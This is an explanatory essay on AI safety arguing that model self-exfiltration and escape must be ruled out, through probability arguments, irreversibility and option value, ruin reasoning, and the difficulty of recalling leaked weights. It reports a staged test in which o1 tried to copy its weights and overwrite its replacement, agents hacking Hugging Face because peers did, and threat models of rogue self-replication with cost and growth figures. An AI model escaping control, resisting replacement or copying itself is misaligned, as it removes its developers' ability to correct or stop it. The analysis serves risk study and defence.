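# Why some catastrophic AI actions must not happen even once

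## Which AI actions are said to be intolerable even once, and why?

Developers can repair most failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems after they happen, but a few possible failures would leave nothing to repair or nobody able to make repairs. Some researchers in AI safety argue that developers must rule these out with high confidence, not just make them unlikely. Their clearest example is an AI model escaping from the company that built it.

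If a chatbot gives a wrong answer once in a thousand times, users can report the errors, and the developer can use the reports to retrain the model and lower the error rate. Some people will have acted on wrong answers in the meantime, but each error does limited damage. If a copy of a model leaves the company even once, however, the company can fix the security flaw that let it out but may have no way to get the copy back or to find out how many others exist.

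### Weights, exfiltration and escape

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors, but running the finished model takes only a few.

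Exfiltration means copying a model's weights out of the developer's control. A thief or an insider could do this. The model itself could also do it in principle, because companies now use models as agents that run commands and move files on company machines. If an agent copies its own weights to an outside computer, this is called self-exfiltration. If the copy then runs where the developer cannot stop it, the model has escaped. A stolen copy that nobody runs is exfiltration without escape, though an escape could follow at any time.

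The two situations differ in whether the owner controls the model. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, an essay from his time at OpenAI, Leike (2023) counts a model as under its owner's control if the owner can take it down, restrict access to it, move it to another server or delete it. His rule of thumb is to ask whether the model runs on the owner's servers. If it runs on someone else's, the owner can contact the administrators, but they may not answer or cooperate, and legal ownership does not help much in the short term.

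By this test, developers lose control of open-weight models on the day they release them, because anyone can then download the weights. Leike describes these models as already exfiltrated. Losing control of a model's weights is therefore ordinary, and some companies do it on purpose. It is intolerable only if the model could do great harm.

### The argument in steps

The case for an unusually strict standard draws on several authors. It has four premises:

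1. An AI system could take some actions that nobody can undo at any realistic cost.
2. Such an action may go unnoticed, or come to light too late for anyone to respond.
3. Engineers usually make a system safe by observing its failures and repairing them. This loop needs failures that somebody notices and that leave time and means for a repair, so it breaks down for these actions.
4. A widely used model has very many opportunities, that is, occasions on which it could take such an action.

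The chance of the action must therefore be very low at each opportunity, and developers need strong grounds for believing that it is.

Losing control of a model's weights is said to be irreversible because weights are easy to copy. Leike considers exfiltration probably impossible to reverse, since the model or anyone else can make backups and the owner would have to find every one. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which addresses the concern that a trained model may reveal personal data about people in its training set, also treats weights as a release that the provider cannot withdraw. Whoever holds them can query the model without limit and inspect its internals, and retraining the model only creates a new release. The assessment therefore depends on evidence from before the release. Safeguards are also weaker after release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observes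 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people can share and modify open-weight models without any oversight, and that no current technique can guarantee safety.

The claim about detection is more tentative. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace them to a cause or recover from them, which makes monitoring after release necessary but insufficient. Their review covers 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rates loss of control as only "weakly plausible". For self-replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help, they found two studies with conflicting results and call the evidence "speculative". These labels grade the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities,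 and they note that the systems studied are already a generation old. The claim about detection should therefore be stated only as a possibility, which is all the argument needs.

Some serious work in AI safety defends fixing failures after they happen. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy for early advanced systems that relies on "catching and fixing misalignment", where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The essay gives top priority to safeguards that let the developer correct course after building or even deploying such a model. That can work while the model is still on the developer's servers. If the model escaped, the developer could no longer fix it, so a company that relies on correction has its own reason to treat escape more strictly than other failures.

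A one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic action is not reassuring when a model has millions of opportunities to take it. Only some uses of a model count as opportunities. A chatbot that only returns text to a customer has few ways to copy its own weights, while an agent working on the company's internal computers may have many.

### A low chance, and good reason to believe in it

The chance of an escape must be low enough, and the developer must have good reason to be confident that it is. The chance depends on the model and the security around it, while confidence depends on the evidence, so a developer can meet either requirement without the other. A developer with excellent records might know almost exactly that a model attempts a forbidden action once in 10,000 opportunities, which is still far too often. Another model might never attempt an escape for as long as it is used, yet nobody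 can distinguish it from a model that would attempt one under conditions the tests left out.

Bostrom (2013) explains in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* why confidence in a risk estimate matters even to someone who cares only about the size of the risk. When a scientific analysis gives a catastrophe an extremely small probability, the probability that the analysis has a hidden, crucial flaw may easily be much greater. If the analysis is flawed, the catastrophe may be fairly likely, so most of the risk comes from the possibility of error. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, takes this point from earlier work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg.

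Some invented figures show the size of the effect. An analysis puts the chance of an escape in a given year at one in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and in that case the chance of an escape is one in a hundred. The overall chance is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the analysis. If the developer improved the model until the analysis gave one in a billion, the overall chance would hardly move. To bring it down, the developer would have to check the analysis more thoroughly, or add a protection that still works if the analysis is wrong.

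Bostrom also gives a more everyday example. A cave is unsafe for a traveller who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it, even if the cave is empty, so the traveller may reasonably stay out.

### How hard is it to undo?

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grades 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Barnett rates subverting the monitoring built into AI hardware as reversible, and losing track of existing AI chips as difficult to reverse. Training a catastrophically dangerous model and releasing it are both rated almost impossible to reverse. A similar scale works for individual failures, though the placings below rest on general reasoning, not measurement.

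| Failure | How hard to undo | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes records that have a backup | Cheap | Restoring the backup |
| An agent sabotages the training of a successor model, and the developer finds out early | Costly | Discarding the affected work and training again from an earlier saved version |
| A person or an AI system releases a dangerous pathogen | Costly at best | Ending the outbreak, which does not bring back the dead and may fail |
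| Weights leak to unknown recipients | Impossible in practice | Finding and deleting every copy |
| AI systems seize power | Impossible in practice | Action by people who have lost the means to act |

These placings depend on circumstances. The deleted records are gone for good if there is no backup. Weights that reached only a small, known group are slightly easier to contain than weights on a public website. Barnett notes that authorities might still stop them from spreading, though it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy. A developer who wants to delete a model has a similar problem, because training spreads many copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett regards proving complete deletion as an unsolved problem.

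Sabotage can change the most over time, from a harm that can be repaired to one that may not be. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes AI agents undermining safety work inside a company, or setting up an unauthorised deployment on its servers, as harms that are "hard to notice and costly to revert". The damage depends mostly on how long the sabotage goes undetected. A developer who finds it in a week loses a week's training. If the sabotaged model has meanwhile helped to train the next one, and that model the one after, the developer may no longer have a version it can trust. The point at which repair becomes impossible may pass unnoticed. Barnett also sees no clear "points of no return" in AI governance in general, and recommends acting early for that reason.

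An irreversible failure can still be tolerable. Losing records that have no backup is usually bearable, and so is the leak of a model too weak to do much harm. Uuk and colleagues cite a scheme by Stix and others that grades loss of control by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). A mild and brief case is a "deviation", a severe but brief one is "bounded" loss of control, and one that is both severe and persistent is "strict" loss of control. The argument for a "not even once" standard applies to strict loss of control. Developers' safety policies concentrate on much the same area. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists thresholds for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research, as well as commitments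 to protect the weights of the more dangerous models from theft.

### From existential risk to self-exfiltration

The idea that some failures allow no second attempt is older than today's AI models. Bostrom applied it to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Societies mostly handle danger reactively, by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and then making a repeat less likely. He argued that this approach fails when there is no opportunity to learn from the failure. People must then foresee the danger, win support for measures against a harm that is still hypothetical, and "get our precautions sufficiently right the first time". Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, later called the AI version of this problem the "first critical try".

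Bostrom thought few institutions could act with such foresight. He warned that clumsy attempts could increase existential risk on balance, for instance if governments used speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties. His reasoning also fits extinction better than escape, because nobody survives an extinction to learn from it, while a developer may learn a good deal from an escape even though this won't recover the weights.

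Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, framed this as a machine learning problem in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people would not accept it happening even once. The definition includes events that do not threaten civilisation, such as his example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential street and hits a pedestrian. Ordinary training by reward adds up a system's scores, which lets many good episodes outweigh one terrible one. Christiano instead measured the probability of catastrophic failure separately from the reward earned if no catastrophe occurs, so that good performance could not make up for a catastrophe.

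In Christiano's scheme, a judge labels catastrophic behaviour in simulated episodes before the system is deployed, when there would be no time to consult the judge. The developer searches for situations that provoke a catastrophe and trains the system on the ones found. Christiano acknowledged that an exhaustive search would take impossibly long. He also assumed that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe whatever the world does, which a reader called a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the world can produce any outcome, no behaviour is safe, so the judge has to assess the decision as well.

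Five years later, in *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) described a setting in which none of this is necessary. He calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only care about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather data and retrain. Mistakes are tolerable in such a setting because retraining changes the system's behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

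Formally, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of ρk√T. Here ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, assuming the system behaves well afterwards, k is the number of decisions before retraining can take account of what happened, and T is the total number of decisions. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks with use. If ρ is 1, k is 100 and the constant factor is 1, the total loss over a million decisions is at most 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it is at most 0.01 per decision.

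The guarantee is meaningful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. An escape can violate that condition in a single step. Since ρ assumes perfect behaviour afterwards, it measures only the damage that later good behaviour cannot make up for. Christiano called the rest of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes" and admitted he did not quite know how to formulate it. Others call it the high-stakes setting, as in the note *low vs high stakes alignment*.

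In the low-stakes case, the mathematical bound holds for simpler learning problems, but for neural networks Christiano offers only an informal argument that something like it should apply. He also thought that a low-stakes world could go badly wrong through many small changes that humans do not understand. A ban on single irreversible actions would not prevent that.

Leike's essay applied this reasoning to self-exfiltration, an action developers could test for. He argued that while a model remains under control, its owner can limit further harm by stopping it after noticing harm. A model able to exfiltrate itself could remove that limit by escaping, either because it is misaligned or because somebody instructed it to escape. Such a model would not necessarily use the ability, but the developer's safety would depend on its alignment, which Leike said would have to be demonstrated. He wanted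 companies to test the ability against their real engineers and the real software that guards their weights.

He concluded that developers must prevent escapes, though he did not claim that every escape would be a catastrophe. He thought an escaped model would probably fall behind newer ones, because it would lack the computing power to build a better successor, and that it might turn to crime to pay its cloud bills. He also argued that better security makes escape harder, but that a model able to get past it will be more capable and therefore more harmful.

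The outside evaluator Apollo Research later tested for the inclination in o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. OpenAI reported the results in the model's safety document, and Willison quotes them in *OpenAI o1 System Card*. When o1 found planted memos that described it as misaligned and about to be replaced, it tried to copy out what it took to be its weights and overwrite the new model in 2 per cent of cases. That figure counts attempts in a staged setting, whereas Leike had asked whether a model could get past a company's actual defences.

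## Why is a small chance per action not small enough?

Apollo found that o1 tried to copy itself out in 2 per cent of staged tests. If every real occasion resembled those tests, a model with that rate would have a 99 per cent chance of trying at least once within about 230 occasions.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that a model takes a catastrophic action with probability p at each opportunity, and that what happens at one opportunity has no bearing on the next. The model avoids the action once with probability 1 − p, twice in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it takes the action at least once is therefore

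1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of a catastrophic action is one in a million per opportunity, the total risk is about 0.1 per cent over a thousand opportunities, about 63 per cent over a million, and more than 99.99 per cent over ten million. While the total risk is small, it roughly equals the chance per opportunity multiplied by the number of opportunities. To keep the total under 1 per cent over a billion opportunities, a developer therefore needs the chance per opportunity to be near 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000,000, which is 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion.

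The same failure rate can be excellent for one product and useless for another. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, worked through three examples from safety engineering: a shutdown system that a nuclear plant needs twice a year for 30 years, a flight-critical system on 400 aircraft of one type, and a critical system in a million cars. Their figures give these chances of at least one failure over the product's life:

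| System | Uses over its life | At one failure in 10 million uses | At one failure in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear shutdown system | 60 | 0.0006% | 0.000006% |
| Flight-critical system | 3.6 million | 30% | 0.4% |
| Critical system in a car | 3 billion | Almost 100% | 95% |

A popular AI model is more like the car than the reactor. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Only some of those queries count as opportunities, but n can still be far larger than the number of queries in any test.

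Opportunities also differ in how dangerous they are. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability and write the total risk as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

One bad query can account for most of the total risk. If 999,999 queries each carry a risk of one in a billion and one more carries a risk of 10 per cent, the total is about 10.1 per cent, nearly all of it from that one query. Jones and colleagues found that the highest risk among a set of queries rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method works only if the test queries resemble the real ones, and they tested it over at most a thousandfold increase in scale.

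### Repairable and terminal failures

Frequent failures are often tolerable if each one can be repaired. For example, a system that earns 10 units a day for 10,000 days would earn 100,000 units if it never failed. If it fails once every ten days on average and each repair uses up 20 units, it fails about 1,000 times and still earns about 80,000 units.

If the failure is terminal, meaning the system can earn nothing afterwards, the same system lasts about ten days. If the developer makes the failure a thousand times rarer, at one in 10,000 days, the system earns only about 63,000 units on average, because an early failure prevents all later earnings. Repairable failures at this lower rate would reduce earnings by just 20 units on average. These figures exclude any damage the terminal failure does to other people.

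An escape would be terminal in this sense if the model, or whoever controlled it, then took away people's ability to respond, but an escape need not lead to that.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) accepts that approximately aligned systems may be good enough for many applications, but argues that rare failures accumulate over millions of uses and that self-replication can let one failure affect many other systems. Repeated use makes a first escape more likely, but self-replication matters more here because it increases the harm from that escape and makes it harder to repair.

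### Copies of one model are not separate draws

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the opportunities are independent, like throws of a die. Copies of an AI model share weights and therefore many of the same dispositions. *The Pando Problem*, a forum post on what counts as an individual AI, suggests that people in AI safety most often treat everything running on one set of weights as a single thing. On that view, a million conversations with one model are more like asking one person a million questions than asking a million people one question each.

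Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that a model would never try to escape, and a 1 per cent chance that it would try at the first good opening. One opportunity in a thousand offers such an opening. The chance of at least one attempt in n opportunities is now

0.01 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

The total chance is about 0.6 per cent after a thousand opportunities and almost 1 per cent after ten thousand. It never exceeds 1 per cent, even after a billion.

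The average chance of an attempt per opportunity is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The simple formula treats the million opportunities as independent, so it would put the chance of at least one attempt above 99.99 per cent, while the true figure in this example is 1 per cent. The model would take ten openings on average in either case. With independent draws, it would almost certainly take at least one, but with a shared disposition there is a 1 per cent chance that it would take a thousand and a 99 per cent chance that it would take none.

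Software engineers have a version of the same result. Bertolino and Strigini consider the probability that a program has no dangerous faults. The program's chance of running without failure never falls below that probability, however long people use it. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that will face 10,000 independent demands. To be 90 per cent sure of no accident, an engineer must show either that the failure rate is at most about one in 100,000 or that there is a 90 per cent chance of no relevant fault. Showing a 90 per cent chance of no relevant fault would also be enough for ten million demands.

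The original formula can still apply if we count models instead of conversations, because each new model may have new dispositions. If a developer releases 100 models in succession, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being one that would escape, the chance that at least one would is again about 63 per cent. Models trained by similar methods may all share a flaw or all lack it, which would lower the figure.

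Some failures are also more like accidents than the result of settled dispositions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. They repeated each task at least 30 times and divided the models' errors into a consistent part and a random part. The random share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

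Their experiments, which used models from 2025, measured the share of errors that were random, not how often any model would attempt an escape. Random errors seem less likely to produce an escape that takes many coordinated steps than a leak that takes one wrong command, such as copying the weights to a public folder. The risk of such accidents still adds up over repeated opportunities, roughly as the simple formula predicts.

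Copies can also influence one another. Großmann quotes METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but noted "peers doing it" and carried on. Its peers' misconduct had apparently become a reason for its own, so treating the agents' actions as independent would have understated the chance of many agents failing together.

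*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the point beyond one company. Only a few well-funded developers can build the leading models, so agents across the economy may run on a small number of similar models and share their weaknesses. Compared with agents that fail independently, these agents are less likely to have any failure on a given day but more likely to fail together. A company might be able to repair one misbehaving agent but not ten thousand at once.

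### From the failure rate to confidence in the model

When the risk comes from a shared disposition, measuring the average failure rate more precisely helps little. The developer needs evidence that distinguishes a model that would never attempt a catastrophic action from one that would attempt it given the opportunity.

Uneventful use provides such evidence under some conditions. In the example above, a dangerous model would have a 63 per cent chance of revealing itself within a thousand opportunities. If those pass without incident, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, and after ten thousand it falls to roughly one in two million. This assumes that the opportunities included openings a dangerous model would have taken. If such a model would wait for a kind of opening that has not yet come up, perhaps because it can recognise a test, the chance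 stays at 1 per cent.

Nobody knows how often a dangerous model would act dangerously, so Strigini and Povyakalo assume the failure rate that gives the worst forecast. That rate is moderate, because a system that fails constantly would already have failed, and one that almost never fails is unlikely to fail in the next period. Suppose engineers start with 50 per cent confidence that a car system has no dangerous fault, and a fleet then runs for a year without failure. Even at the worst-case rate, the chance of another year without failure is above 80 per cent. If they start with 90 per cent confidence, it is above 95 per cent.

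In the AI example, the method puts the risk for a second period as long as the first at no more than about 0.25 per cent, down from 1 per cent. Over longer periods, the worst case rises back towards 1 per cent. The method also assumes that future conditions will be like past ones, which is doubtful if a model gains access to new tools or moves to a different job.

Engineers can be highly confident that a program has no fault and still not know how bad a fault would be if there were one. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to make its mission fail. They conclude that realistic testing is worthwhile even when engineers have good reason to think a program is correct, because a single test can expose a fault like that.

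The argument for safety may itself be wrong, which was Bostrom's point about extremely small probabilities. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg tried to estimate how common such mistakes are. They cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They treat such rates as a lower bound on serious error because many flawed papers are never retracted.

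A second argument helps if it does not depend on the first. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. Two safety tests that a model could recognise in the same way are not independent, so adding the second reduces the risk by much less.

### The value of being able to stop

Economists have identified another reason for caution, which applies even when the possible loss is moderate. After an irreversible action, people can't use what they learn later to change course. Arrow and Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in a separate paper that year. For example, people may have to decide whether to build on a tract of wild land now or leave it alone until they better understand its value. The OECD describes "quasi-option value" as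 the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

In a two-period example, an action brings a gain of 1 in each period if it is harmless. There is a 0.1 chance that it is harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 15 in the second period unless somebody stops it. Everyone learns whether the action is harmful at the start of the second period.

| Choice | First period | Second period if harmless (0.9) | Second period if harmful (0.1) | Expected value |
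|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act irreversibly | 1 | 1 | −15 | 0.4 |
| Wait and learn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Act reversibly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |

An analyst who ignored learning would recommend acting irreversibly, because acting has a positive expected value and waiting would seem to be worth nothing. Without new information, acting in the second period would have an expected value of −0.6, so nobody would do it. With learning, waiting is worth 0.9 and becomes the better choice. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages.

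Economists measure the advantage of waiting in two ways. The quasi-option value is the gain from learning for someone who has kept the choice open. In the example it is 0.9, the difference between waiting with and without new information. The measure associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the two measures in this way, though Fisher argued that they were formally equivalent. Neither depends on a dislike of risk, so a decision-maker who cares only about the average result would still wait.

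The example also shows how much stricter a developer should be when an action is irreversible. Without learning, acting irreversibly is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 12.5 per cent. With learning, the limit falls to one in 15, or about 6.7 per cent. If the possible loss were 15,000 instead of 15, the limit would be one in 15,000. Option value therefore lowers the acceptable risk, but not to zero.

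Waiting has this value only if people learn something while they wait. If a developer can discover whether a model is dangerous only by deploying it, they gain no information from leaving it unused. The rule that irreversibility favours caution also has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

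Acting reversibly is the best choice in the example by a wide margin. For an AI developer, this roughly corresponds to running a model on its own servers, where the developer can switch it off. Publishing the weights corresponds to acting irreversibly. The 1.9 figure assumes that somebody notices the harm in time and that switching the model off works. If the model escaped, the developer would move from the third row of the table to the first without choosing to.

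### The ruin argument

A more radical argument holds that some risks should never be weighed against benefits. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues start with a gambler who loses everything and cannot keep betting. They call this ruin and compare it to an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave.

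If someone repeatedly takes a fixed risk of ruin, even one in 10,000, the chance of eventual ruin approaches 100 per cent. Anyone who finds the risk acceptable once has the same reason to accept it the next time. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

One argument is that if harm is measured by adding up destruction over time, permanent destruction is an infinite loss. Any probability of it above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. On this view, doubt about the probability strengthens the case for precaution, because evidence of ruin comes too late to act on.

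Taleb and colleagues apply the argument only to harm that spreads through a whole system. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because they regard its accidents as local, and include genetically modified crops because these can spread beyond control, a judgement that critics dispute. A model that escaped and copied itself from machine to machine would resemble the crops if it were capable enough to threaten everyone, whereas the harm from an agent that deletes a company's files would be local.

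The conclusion that no probability is small enough depends on the loss being infinite. If civilisation would end some day anyway, humanity's future is finite, and losing it would be an enormous but finite loss. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so a small enough probability makes the risk acceptable. For example, an action with a benefit of 1 and a possible loss of a million breaks even at a probability of one in a million.

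Treating ruin as an infinite loss also makes it impossible to compare bad options by their expected losses. A plan with a 10 per cent chance of ruin and a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance would have the same infinite expected loss, although the second is far safer. If doing nothing carries any chance of ruin, its expected loss is infinite too, so the argument gives no reason to choose it over either plan.

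The larger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which a risk should still be taken seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this principle and considers the objection that it would forbid almost anything for which someone claimed a large enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for AI development as a whole, but it does not settle what to do about one opportunity with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. The relevant figure there is the total chance over all opportunities.

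Ruin is inevitable only if exposure to the risk is unlimited. At a risk of one in 10,000 each time, ten exposures carry a total risk of about 0.1 per cent, and 10,000 carry about 63 per cent. A company that plans to use a risky model for one month before replacing it with a safer one is in a position like the first case. This is true only if it actually stops, and the argument from repetition is a good reason to doubt that it will.

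Ruin may also never come if the risk falls quickly enough. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks add up to 2 per cent, and the chance that ruin ever comes is just under 2 per cent. In general, the risks must add up to a finite total over all future years.

A slower decline does not meet that condition. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain. But the total risk over the first century is only about 5 per cent, and it would take some 10⁴³ years to reach 63 per cent, so the eventual certainty has little bearing on a decision.

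It is an open question whether the yearly risk from AI will fall. Better security would lower it, while more capable models and wider use would raise it. An argument that assumes the yearly chance of ruin is fixed, or that it falls, therefore needs to support that assumption.

The shared-disposition example is another exception, because the ruin theorem applies to a risk that is definitely present at every exposure. If there is a 99 per cent chance that a model has no tendency to escape, the total risk from that tendency is at most 1 per cent, however long the developer uses the model. If the model does have the tendency, ruin may be close to certain, and further use does not reduce the risk the developer takes by not knowing which kind of model it has.

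### When ruling out means making low enough

Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are "practically of probability zero", since the Earth has survived an immense number of natural variations. Accepting such risks implies that there is some level below which a risk no longer counts. Ord and colleagues think any argument for safety could be wrong, but they also accept a small remaining doubt if the risk it leaves is small compared with the stakes.

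For a finite loss and a limited period, ruling out an escape therefore means keeping its total probability below some stated level. Two terms make up most of that total:

total risk ≈ u + n × p.

Here u is the chance that the model has a disposition to escape and will find an opening, p is the chance of an accidental escape at each opportunity, and n is the number of opportunities. If u is 1 per cent, p is 10⁻¹¹ and n is a billion, the total chance of escape is about 2 per cent. Reducing p a thousandfold lowers the total to about 1 per cent, and reducing p further barely changes it.

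To bring the total down to 0.1 per cent, a developer could allow half of that for accidents and half for a dangerous disposition. The chance of an accident would then have to be at most one in two trillion per opportunity, and the chance of a dangerous disposition at most one in 2,000. If the 0.1 per cent had to cover 20 separate models, each with a billion opportunities, both limits would be 20 times stricter.

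One way to rule out a catastrophe is to change the available choices so that ruin is no longer a possible result, as Taleb and colleagues recommend. A developer can do this in part by keeping the model's weights on machines that its agents cannot reach. This reduces n even if the developer knows nothing about the model's dispositions. The developer must then be confident that the barrier works, allowing for the chance that somebody has configured it wrongly.

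## Can an escaped model be recalled or shut down?

If the security around a model's weights fails, the developer must recover every copy held outside the company and, as a separate problem, stop any copy that is running. Police might seize the server running a stolen model while another copy sits unused on a disk elsewhere. A copy might also keep running on an identified machine because it is in a country that refuses to help.

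Nobody has a method for recovering an escaped model's weights with certainty. People might be able to stop the running copies, depending on how capable the model is, what hardware it needs and whether anyone is helping it.

### Recovering every copy

Leike pointed out that to recall or shut down an escaped model, its owner would have to find every copy of the weights. Searching known machines can't show that no copies remain elsewhere.

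Barnett considers a much easier case than an escape, in which the model has never left its developer and the developer sincerely wants to delete it. Rival governments would still want proof. The developer could keep tamper-proof logs of the training, but somebody might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips. The developer's own staff could do this far more easily than an outsider. Inspectors also cannot rule out that someone made a copy before they arrived. Barnett concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments should at least monitor what its developer runs and keep watching for leaks. Proving deletion after an escape is harder because nobody has logs from an unknown recipient's machines.

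In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted them on a public forum as a file-sharing download, so people who downloaded the files could also pass them on. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not reach those on private computers. The leak led to no known catastrophe, and Meta itself published the weights of the next version that July. Because LLaMA was too weak to do great harm, the case shows how quickly weights can spread but not how dangerous a leak could be.

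Today's larger models are not much harder to copy. The biggest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. One of today's top open models is about one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in a little over two hours.

Barnett grades four of 15 developments as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Most of the reversible ones are political. For example, a state that refuses international inspections may later change its mind. The five that are almost impossible to reverse all involve information that people can copy: more efficient training methods, new approaches to building AI, and the development or release of dangerous models, including models that can run without human help. These grades are one author's judgement, but the pattern makes sense because a government cannot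 make everyone forget a method or delete a file.

### What a running copy needs

A running copy needs a computer with suitable processors, electricity and usually a network connection. If a person is running it, the authorities can try to arrest that person, although this may not help if the person works for a hostile state. They don't have this option if the model keeps itself running without a human operator.

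In 2024, METR described a possible future threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown without a human owner. The agents would need income or some other way to get computers, and they would have to grow in number and survive attempts to shut them down. At that time, nobody had published a test in which a model broke into a computer and then set up a copy of itself there.

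An escaped model would be fairly cheap to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for a processor that can run a small but capable model at $1 to $2 an hour. Running one copy continuously would therefore cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A larger model on two faster processors would cost about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. One person's wages could cover either, but an agent would also have to open accounts, receive payments and avoid the attention of banks and cloud companies. An agent that takes over other people's computers avoids the rent, but the owners may find and remove it.

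Growth depends on how many working successors each copy leaves, on average, before somebody removes it. If a copy tries m targets and succeeds at each with probability q, the average is

R = m × q.

R is the average number of new copies that each escaped copy makes, and epidemiologists use a similar number for infectious diseases. If R is below 1, the population dies out, and if R is above 1, it can grow. Suppose that each copy can try 20 targets and succeeds at one in ten, so that R is 2. A single escaped copy's line would still have about an 18 per cent chance of dying out by luck. Otherwise its descendants would multiply until suitable targets ran short. If defenders worked fast enough to limit each copy to five attempts, R would fall to 0.5, and the whole line would average two copies, including the first.

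Defenders can end an outbreak by removing copies faster than the copies can replace themselves, even if they can't find every copy at once. Ending it for good is harder, because one forgotten copy on a backup disk could start another outbreak.

Early tests measured the necessary skills separately. RepliBench, from AISI, covers obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing a model on new computers and keeping it there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If attempts are independent, a model meets that standard if it succeeds about 7 per cent of the time. A model can also do well on separate steps but have a low chance of completing the whole process. If it succeeds at each of five steps 60 per cent of the time, it completes all five in a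 row only 8 per cent of the time.

AISI's measure of models' ability to replicate themselves rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI saw no model spontaneously attempt to do so in its tests.

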